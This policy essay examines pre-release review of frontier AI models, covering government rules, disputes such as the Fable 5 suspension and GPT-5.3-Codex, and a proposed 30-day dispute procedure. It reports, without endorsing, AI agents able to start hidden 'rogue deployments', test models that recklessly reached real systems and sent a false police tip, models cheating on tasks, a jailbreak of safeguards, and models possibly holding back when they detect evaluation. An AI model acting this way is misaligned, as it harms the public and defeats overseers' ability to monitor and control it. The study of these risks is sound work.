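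METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one. It concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down.

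The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits after reading their comments. But until a company approved the use of its unpublished information, it could leave the project for any reason without outsiders finding out. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether another company started and withdrew, which is the kind of uncertainty that stops unravelling.

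METR did not tie this assessment to any model's release. Its *Progress Report* calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than reviews of a single model at release. A company's staff may use a powerful model long before the public can, so a review just before public release would miss that period. The release date still matters a great deal for misuse by customers.

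METR says it is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It therefore depends on the cooperation of the companies it assesses, and it acknowledged in the *Frontier Risk Report* that this had influenced its work. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

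The companies in these records chose to take part in a review or, in DeepMind's case, to publish a safety case that others could criticise. Developers with weaker evidence may have done neither. METR agreed with the main conclusion in its reviews of the 2025 pilot, the Opus 4.6 report and the February 2026 section on automated research, but these three agreements are weak evidence of how often developers are right. If developers had commissioned six reviews and blocked publication of three unfavourable ones, the public would see the same three agreements.

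Outside reviews can change what a developer reports or tests. Outside questions led Anthropic to correct an answer about its own training, and outside recommendations changed OpenAI's tests before a release. The records do not show how often a review would do this, or whether it made any release decision more accurate. There is no record of what OpenAI would have decided about gpt-oss without the recommendations, and the reviews of Anthropic's and DeepMind's documents came after the models were in use.

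## Current rules on review before release, and disputes that surfaced afterwards

METR reviewed Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence by invitation, and either company could have refused. Several governments now have rules or agreements for the most capable models. Most get a developer to show something around the time of release, but hardly any let an outsider hold the release back.

| Rule or agreement | What the developer shows, and to whom | When | Who can delay the release |
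|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | The model, to federal agencies, if the developer chooses | For up to 30 days before selected partners get it | Nobody, under the order itself |
| US government testing agreements | The model, to a testing centre in the Commerce Department | By arrangement, often before release | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model and sometimes its safeguards, to the institute | By arrangement, often before release | Nobody |
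| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A report on the model's risks, to the European Commission | Normally by the day of release | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model, to the public | By the day of release | Nobody, but the state can seek fines afterwards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents, to the public and a state office | From January 2027 | Nobody, but the state can seek fines afterwards |

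### The American executive order

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a review of one danger, a model's ability to attack computer systems. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to devise classified tests of that ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

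A developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when those partners get the model. If they get it two weeks before the public release, the government's access could begin 44 days before that release.

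An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued this would slow their releases. Ninety days would probably have left time to run the longest tests, fix a fault and test again, which is hard to do in 30.

The order contains no procedure for disagreement, so a developer cannot formally contest the NSA's decision about its model. Because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", the developer may not learn how they reached that decision. Outside evaluators have no role. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, and it rules out using this process as a basis for compulsory licensing.

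Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know what the unpublished August framework contained. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described parts of it, citing sources briefed on White House meetings. The framework covers models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. That omission is strange, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already copied.

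Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the release version. Testing a nearly finished model avoids a dispute about whether the results apply to the final product, but leaves less time to act on those results. Several offices review the models instead of a single agency, so a developer could receive conflicting objections.

The main federal change since August came in October, when the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose security incidents involving their models and repair the damage. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the announcement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The duty applies only after an incident, so it adds nothing to the review before release.

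### Government testers

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with the government.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving government partners early access to a model and its safeguards, letting them run their own tests and having them work alongside its technical staff. This would give them much more than the black-box access that most outside evaluators have. But the commitment covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not specify who decides whether a model qualifies. It also did not promise to delay a release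 until the testers were satisfied.

The centre has since become less visible. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the executive order into effect. The centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that the centre was still not publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

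The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, can test a model thoroughly and tell the developer what it found, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. The Trump administration had asked American companies not to share new models with the institute before release, but dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. An evaluator that relies on developers to grant access voluntarily can therefore lose that access even when it has no dispute with them.

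### The European Union: a report on release day

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only law in the table that lets a regulator take a model off the market because of its risks. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

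A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign still have to comply with the Act. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the European market. A signatory acting in good faith has up to 15 more working days to finish the full report if it provides an interim one on time.

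The report must justify the decision to release the model and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. METR had asked Anthropic for something similar, complaining about a lack of falsifiable predictions. The Code also normally requires testing by independent outside evaluators. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and developers that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator.

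The report may arrive on release day, so the AI Office may have no chance to dispute it before the model is released. After release, the AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to test it. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal warning about a model.

Before demanding changes, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Of all these rules, this comes closest to a pretrial settlement conference, with the advantage that a regulator can enforce the result. However, the Act does not require the dialogue to happen before release or to include the outside evaluator who raised the objection.

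The Act allowed the Commission to fine these developers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to tell whether the threat of a fine improves the reports.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

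Under SB 53, a developer can leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. American courts impose a similar duty on a party that withholds a privileged document, but they also let the other side ask a judge to order the document's release. SB 53 does not give outside evaluators that option.

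Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They send the same office regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, which partly covers the period that a review at public release would miss. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. The law's effect will depend on such practical decisions, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was still examining a year after the law passed.

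New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's first version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law follows California's approach instead, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Congress may override parts of the law. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

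### GPT-5.6: a delay before release

A search in December 2026 found no public case in which, before a release, a government tester and a developer both stated how they interpreted the same disputed test. The closest example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, a reference to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government had already seen what GPT-5.6 could do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant agencies had tested and approved it.

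Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed and told customers that the government would have to clear them before they could use the new model. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the process was "not our preferred long term model". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. The launch was set for 9 July, two weeks after the request became public.

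It is unclear what those two weeks achieved, because neither side published the test results or said whether OpenAI had changed the safeguards because of them. The tests may have uncovered a serious fault that OpenAI quietly fixed, or they may have confirmed what officials already knew. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, warned that with such restrictions the country was departing at its peril from a strategy built on innovation.

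Confidentiality may explain why there are no clearer cases. The federal tests are classified, the American testing centre has stopped publishing, and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a fault they have fixed. The lack of public disagreements is therefore very weak evidence that testers and developers usually agree.

### Fable 5: withdrawn three days after launch

Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 request, the government intervened against Anthropic after a release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was meant for the public.

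| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before 9 June | The US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic cuts off everyone |
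| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The government did this without using the executive order. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so a partial ban became complete. Even if a developer regards the order's 30-day review as optional, the government has other ways to stop a model.

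Both sides could have known before the launch that the safeguards were imperfect. Anthropic had warned publicly that people would probably find ways around them, although no tester had yet found one that worked for a wide range of dangerous tasks. The new information was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The government learned of the report and issued a directive to suspend access to the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

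The main dispute was over what the model's answers showed. Anthropic accepted that the model had produced them but denied that they showed any unusual danger. It later gave the same task to other models and found that all of them, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. According to Anthropic, which had the most to gain from this account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, but he did not say whether the original concern had been justified.

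The two sides might have avoided some of this by agreeing before the launch on how serious a bypass would have to be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that the industry had no such standard and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
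- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

With a scale like this, officials could have asked for a comparison with weaker models before acting, and the Amazon report would probably have scored low on the first point. But a scale would not settle every case. The government may have thought even a small chance of serious harm justified acting at once, and if the danger had been real, waiting for Anthropic's reply would have left the public exposed to it.

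The dispute ended in a compromise that, like some of the settlements in Ontario, did not establish who had been right. Anthropic considered the reported behaviour routine defensive work, but trained a new filter that blocks it more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming requests more often.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: what had the developer promised?

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in early February 2026, was largely about the wording of the company's safety framework. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework called for special safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and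 had therefore broken SB 53.

OpenAI replied that a model needed the safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

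The underlying dispute was about whether OpenAI's evidence was valid. OpenAI had concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this capability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks independently.

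Before the release, OpenAI knew the model's rating, its own interpretation of the framework and the limits of its tests. Outsiders could have noticed the unclear sentence, but they had no reason to ask about it until a model reached the "high" level. At a short meeting a few weeks earlier, like a pretrial conference to narrow the issues, someone could have exposed the problem by asking which safeguards the framework required for this model. OpenAI could then have rewritten the sentence or added the safeguards. The meeting would not have settled whether the autonomy tests were good enough, because that would have required better tests.

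SB 53 gave nobody an occasion to question a developer's safety evidence before release. It also makes a developer's own promises binding, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones, since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. Nolan reported in February that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Without a ruling, other developers would not learn whether an ambiguous framework protects them.

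### Tests that reached real systems

In the third case, Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. CBS News had counted four such incidents by 10 September. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet.

The testers apparently believed that the test networks were closed. Someone who had not built the environment and knew nothing about the model could have discovered that they weren't by trying to reach an outside website from inside it before the test began. A reviewer who saw only the scores would not have discovered the problem, which is a reason for developers to disclose how they ran their tests as well as the results.

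The incidents are harder to interpret as evidence about the models. If the faulty setup fully explains them, Anthropic only needs to fix its networks. But Anthropic concluded in September that the models were also to blame, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. The worry here is that a model could mistake the real world for a test and do damage, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

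More incidents emerged in October. According to Curi and colleagues, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody hacked its systems. A model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the first visa application went unnoticed for about four months.

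A duty to disclose known problems would not have revealed that application in June, because Anthropic evidently did not know about it. A developer may not have looked through all the evidence it holds. American courts address this problem with Rule 26, which requires a party to disclose what is reasonably available to it, even if it has not finished investigating its own case. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to search its test records for contact with real systems before relying on those tests.

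### The cases nobody sees

In each of these three cases, an earlier step that might have helped is easy to identify, partly because the outcome is now known. Before February, the unclear sentence about cybersecurity was one of many in OpenAI's framework. If a reviewer had found 50 sentences that someone could misread, clearing up all of them might have taken weeks, and 49 might never have mattered. A fair estimate of the value of an early meeting has to include the time spent clearing up the other 49.

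The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that government testers raise 40 serious objections in a year. Developers fix the problem in 30 cases, and the public hears nothing. In the other ten they release the model unchanged, and four of those releases lead to an incident or a public dispute. Someone who studies only those four will find an ignored objection every time, and may conclude that ignoring one always leads to trouble, when it did so in four cases out of ten. They also cannot tell from those four cases how many of the 30 fixes were necessary, or how many days the fixes delayed release.

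A dispute settled quietly may have been settled well or badly. A tester may have withdrawn a sound objection under pressure, leaving a fault that may not have caused visible harm yet, or a developer may have weakened a useful model to satisfy an objection that was wrong. Incident reports will seldom reveal either mistake. To count such mistakes, someone would have to record every objection on the day it was raised, including those later withdrawn, and check years afterwards which ones were right.

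## A dispute procedure for the weeks before release, step by step

Several parts of a dispute procedure for AI releases already exist. METR grades its objections, English courts can make opposing experts sign a joint statement, and the FDA meets companies before they apply. The timetable below combines such steps into one 30-day procedure, which nobody has tried on a real release. Thirty days is the most time that the American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government.

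| Day | Step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Developer and evaluator agree on tests, thresholds, a panel and a default outcome | Stops either side from moving the line after seeing the scores |
| 1 | Developer gives access to the nearly finished model and discloses all relevant results, favourable or not | Tells the evaluator what to ask about |
| 1–9 | Evaluator runs its own tests | Reveals disagreements while there is time to act |
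| 10–13 | Each side answers the other's written questions within two days | Clears up misunderstandings |
| 15 | Experts from both sides sign a joint statement | Separates agreed points from disputed ones |
| 16–24 | Both sides run one decisive test for each major dispute | Produces evidence that neither side has yet |
| 26 | Panel holds a half-day hearing | Lets the panel question both experts together |
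| 29 | Panel publishes its decision, with reasons and any dissent | Lets others check the reasoning later |
| 30 | The decision, or the default outcome, takes effect | Ends the wait |

This is a tight schedule. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. In its example of good practice, an imaginary developer releases a model 33 days after testing ends. According to the paper, some real developers have allowed only hours or days.

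In an invented case, a developer tests a new model on 200 hacking tasks in closed practice networks, and the model solves 24 (12%). An outside evaluator gives the same model a larger budget and better software tools, and it solves 62 (31%). The two sides agreed beforehand that a score of 25% or more would trigger restrictions, so the two results would lead to different decisions.

If the evaluator had scored 19%, the difference would not have mattered, and the procedure could have stopped on day 9. Differences in scores are so common that a procedure triggered by every one would hardly ever stop. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published test results. In 98% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, the scores differed by more than 5% in 52% of cases.

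### Before the first day

The developer and the evaluator would agree on the threshold while the model was still in training, before either had a score to defend. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers state in advance, publicly or to a credible third party, which results would change their conclusion. In their example, the developer tells British and American government testers that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. A developer may change its interpretation later, but it should say so openly.

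Experts could help choose the number. In another of their examples, eight biosecurity specialists use a version of the Delphi method, in which people give their opinions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, they agree on which scores would worry them. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a larger Delphi project, Evals-consensus, which aims to build agreement on evaluation practice among people from government, industry and research. Shared standards would save each developer and evaluator from negotiating the basics. A search in December 2026 did not find the project's full results, so it is unclear how much the participants agreed on.

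The agreement must also specify how hard testers should try to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests that compare models under identical conditions from tests of the most a model can do. A standard setup works for comparing models but can understate a model's ability. In the invented case, the developer used the same setup as for its previous models, while the evaluator tried to imitate a capable attacker. Both followed the agreement, because it set a threshold of 25% without saying which kind of test would count.

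If the two sides still disagree at the end, a panel of three decides. The developer chooses one member, the evaluator chooses another, and those two choose the chair. If they cannot agree on a chair within a week, a government testing institute appoints one. A separate case manager runs the timetable and the discussions but, like the judge at an Ontario pretrial conference, does not decide the case.

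The panel decides only whether the model has crossed the threshold. The people who set the threshold have already decided how much risk the public should accept. If someone reopens that question, a regulator decides it where the law gives one that power, and otherwise the developer's board does. No American law would force a developer to obey the panel, but a developer that wrote the procedure into its published safety framework could be fined under California's SB 53 for ignoring the result.

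The evaluator needs protection too, because it may hope for access to the developer's next model. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as evaluators' conflicts of interest and the access they had. Disclosing these helps readers judge a report but does not make the evaluator less dependent on the developer. The access agreement should therefore run for the full 30 days, and the developer should not be able to cancel it because of an objection. Both sides should also publicly announce that the review has begun. The terms could start from AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites from a forum whose founding members include METR and RAND.

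Evaluators may also depend on developers for money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on a single developer. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for legal protection for outside evaluators. Neither measure would stop an evaluator from softening its criticism in the hope of being invited back. If the fund or a government institute assigned evaluators to models, the developer would have less power to reward a friendly evaluator.

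### Evidence and written questions

On day 1 the developer hands over a list of every relevant test it has run, including those it abandoned. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), participants from industry said their companies relied heavily on internal evaluations, which they rarely share with outsiders. For each test, the list gives the model version, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use, all of which OpenAI recommends reporting.

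In the invented case, the list includes a small trial that the developer left out of its summary. Someone gave the model five times the usual budget on 50 of the tasks, and it solved 11, or 22%. With so few tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%, so the developer had a plausible reason to ignore the result. But the evaluator can learn from the trial that budget might matter, and whom to ask about it.

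Developers will object that disclosure on this scale could leak trade secrets or teach attackers how to misuse the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a note from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. In this case, the public would see the scores, the threshold, the number of tasks and the panel's reasons. The panel and the evaluator's expert would read the full logs on the developer's computers. The developer would also receive details of any successful attack on its safeguards so it could repair them.

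Some secrets could still leak, and public readers would have to trust people who had seen the withheld details. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent third party review those details and sign a statement for the public report. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in February 2026 that what evaluators should share was still an open question among members of an international network of government AI institutes.

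The two sides exchange written questions on days 10 to 13. Each side marks its five most important questions, and the other side answers those first so that they don't get lost in a long list. The evaluator asks why the developer stopped the 50-task trial, and the developer replies that the larger budget was too expensive for routine testing. The developer asks which tasks the evaluator used while improving its setup, and the evaluator answers that it used all 200.

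That answer weakens the evaluator's case. *Best Practice*, also from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends adjusting a setup on one group of tasks, typically 70–80% of them, and reporting the score on a separate group. It describes failing to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An evaluator that keeps adjusting its tools until the model solves particular tasks may have found tricks that work only on those tasks. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is what the developer and the evaluator now disagree about.

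### What the experts sign

By day 15 the experts can agree on most of the facts. Both sides tested the same version of the model, it solved 24 tasks in one setup and 62 in the other, and the threshold is 25%. They disagree about why the scores differ. The evaluator's expert says the developer's elicitation was weak. The developer's expert thinks the evaluator fitted its tools to the tasks and the model may have cheated on some of them.

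Each expert also writes down what result would change their mind. An expert who can't name one either has an objection that no test could settle or is using it to gain time. In either case, the dispute goes to the hearing without a test. The statement also records any change of position since the experts' first reports, which makes it harder for a confident expert to talk the other into a false agreement.

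The developer's own staff may disagree too. Under STREAM, a developer must state whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose, even if none did. For full marks, it must also summarise them and explain how it handled them, for example by consulting independent experts or telling senior leaders before the release. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three of the eight people on a safety team dissent. One finds some observations more worrying than the scores, another wants four to six more weeks of testing, and the third thinks the model will improve faster than the team has assumed.

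In the example, three outside specialists review the dissent for three days and support the majority by two to one. The chief executive and the head of safety then keep the risk rating but order closer monitoring and an earlier retest. This process would fit easily into 30 days, but it leaves the final decision with the company. A developer could also satisfy STREAM by reporting the dissent on release day, too late for outsiders to act on it. Attaching the dissent to the joint statement on day 15 would prevent this delay. In the invented case, the panel would then learn two weeks before its decision that an engineer had argued internally that 12% was too low because of the 50-task trial.

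### A test that separates the two explanations

Recent results make both explanations plausible. According to OpenAI, when the AI Security Institute increased the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. If that was a relative gain, the same gain would raise the developer's 12% to only about 19%, and the evaluator's better tools would have to account for the rest of the difference.

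But a generous setup can give a model more chances to cheat. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR's reviewers discounted the tasks where it had exploited shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In the invented case, the evaluator's score would drop below 25% if 13 of the model's 62 successes turned out to be false.

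The decisive test needs tasks that neither side has seen. Nobody could write enough of them in a week, so a government institute writes 200 in advance and keeps them sealed. On day 16 both sides freeze their setups, and the institute runs each setup on the sealed tasks. Two reviewers then check the logs of successful attempts for cheating, without knowing which setup produced each log.

| If the scores differed because of | Developer's setup should score | Evaluator's setup should score |
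|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation by the developer | About 12% | About 31% |
| Tools fitted to the old tasks, or cheating | About 12% | Much closer to 12% |

This test would miss a third possibility, that the model recognised both setups as tests and held back in both. OpenAI reports that the evaluator Apollo found signs that GPT-5.5 suspected it was being evaluated in 52% of samples where a high score could lead to restrictions on the model. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but another model might not. The panel should therefore treat the higher valid score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

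Testing hacking skills is also risky. OpenAI (2026) described two outside evaluations in which its models reached real systems. In one, the AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test to the internet but did not tell the models how they could use the connection. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity in about an hour. In the other, the testing company Irregular connected its environment by mistake, and the model attacked a real website that had the same name as an imaginary target. The plan for a decisive test should list the systems the model may touch and the events that would end the test, and someone should check that the environment is isolated before the test starts. If an accident stops the test, the dispute will probably still be open on day 30.

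On the sealed tasks, the developer's setup solves 26 of 200, or 13%. The evaluator's setup solves 58, but the reviewers reject four of those successes, leaving 54, or 27%. The 14-point gap is far larger than chance would normally produce, so weak elicitation explains most of the original 19-point gap. The developer was right, though, that the evaluator's first score was somewhat too high.

The result still does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. With 200 tasks, a score of 27% is compatible with a true success rate from about 21% to 34%. The institute would need roughly 1,900 tasks to show that a model scoring 27% was really above 25%. ISED recommends that almost every evaluation report this kind of range, and the two sides had agreed that the question would count as settled only if the whole range fell on one side of 25%. A score of 14% would have cleared the model, and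 34% would have confirmed the evaluator's concern.

### The hearing and the decision

The hearing on day 26 lasts half a day and deals only with points the joint statement lists as disputed. The two experts give concurrent evidence to the panel. Neither side may introduce new results after day 25, because the other would have no time to check them.

The main question now is whether a real attacker could use the evaluator's setup. The developer's expert argues that hardly anyone would spend so much on each attempt. But if an attempt costs $400 and 27% of attempts succeed, one success costs about $1,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report this cost where they can measure it, since a low success rate may still matter if repeated attempts are cheap.

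On day 29 the panel publishes its decision. Two members conclude that the evaluator's setup was realistic but that 200 tasks were too few to show which side of the threshold the model is on. The third would release the model without restrictions, because the evaluator has not shown that the model crossed the threshold. Publishing the dissent takes almost no extra work and lets outsiders compare each member's reasons with what later happens, whether attackers use the model within months or no misuse ever appears.

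### If the dispute is still open on day 30

The default outcome, agreed before the first day, now applies. The developer may release the model to the public with a filter that blocks hacking requests, and may give the unfiltered version to security teams it has vetted. These restrictions last for another 30 days. During that time, the institute writes and runs more tasks, and the developer reports how the security teams use the model. If the range still includes 25% on day 60, the panel must base its decision on the best estimate. If that estimate were 27%, the restrictions would stay until the developer improved its safeguards.

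An unrestricted release by default would reward a developer for answering slowly, while an indefinite delay would reward an evaluator for continuing to object. A restricted release with an end date has drawbacks for both sides, though it favours caution and will sometimes restrict a harmless model for a month. It also requires a working filter, so if testers have already found an easy way around the filter, the default should be a release to vetted users only.

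Either side may still try to exploit the timetable. The developer could leave an alarming test off its list or hand over thousands of pages at the last minute. If someone discovers an unlisted test, the restrictions apply automatically and the 30 days begin again. An evaluator could raise dozens of objections to cause delay, so only a result beyond a threshold can open a major dispute, and each evaluator can open at most three. These limits could exclude a sound objection that nobody has yet designed a test for, but the evaluator could still publish it alongside the decision.

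A developer that waits 30 days could lose customers to rivals that skip the procedure, and only a developer that promised to wait risks a fine under SB 53. The procedure adds no delay if it runs while the government is testing the model anyway. Large customers could ask to see the panel's decision before buying, and a public register of completed reviews would show which developers had avoided one. Only a law covering every developer would remove the advantage of skipping the procedure.

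A restriction also achieves little if a competitor already sells an equally capable model. The panel should therefore run existing models on some of the sealed tasks and take the results into account.

### Would monitoring and liability do more for the money?

Some people would rather spend the money on monitoring after release. Reviewers have to guess before release which dangers matter, and monitoring can detect the ones nobody thought to test. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, lists over-emphasis on testing before release among the problems with current practice. McCaslin and colleagues note that people very often find ways to improve a model's performance after its release, so even a correct decision can soon be out of date. In one of their examples, performance improves by a factor of 1.3 within three to four months. A model that passed the decisive test with a score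 of 20% would then reach 26%.

Liability could make the panel unnecessary. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused, it would have a strong reason to find serious faults, and it knows far more about the model than any outsider can learn in 30 days. It could spend three months testing a risky model and only three days on a harmless one. Courts would consider only the few models that caused harm, and they would have evidence of what had happened instead of forecasts. Nobody would need to agree on thresholds or vet panel members, and the public would not have to wait for the many models that turn out to be safe.

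The costs can also favour monitoring. With the values in the earlier delay calculation, the expected harm is $10 million, and the dispute procedure prevents $4 million of it. The procedure costs $5.5 million, of which $4.5 million is for 30 days of delay and $1 million is for staff and false alarms. If monitoring costs $1 million and catches misuse early enough to prevent 30% of the harm, or $3 million, it prevents about four times as much harm per dollar as the procedure.

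With these invented values, a government or company with $1 million to spend should buy monitoring first. The procedure may still be worth adding, because it would prevent 40% of the $7 million of expected harm that remains after monitoring, or $2.8 million. It costs $1 million if it runs alongside government testing and adds no delay. Each day of delay it adds costs another $150,000, so it stops being worthwhile if it adds more than 12 days.

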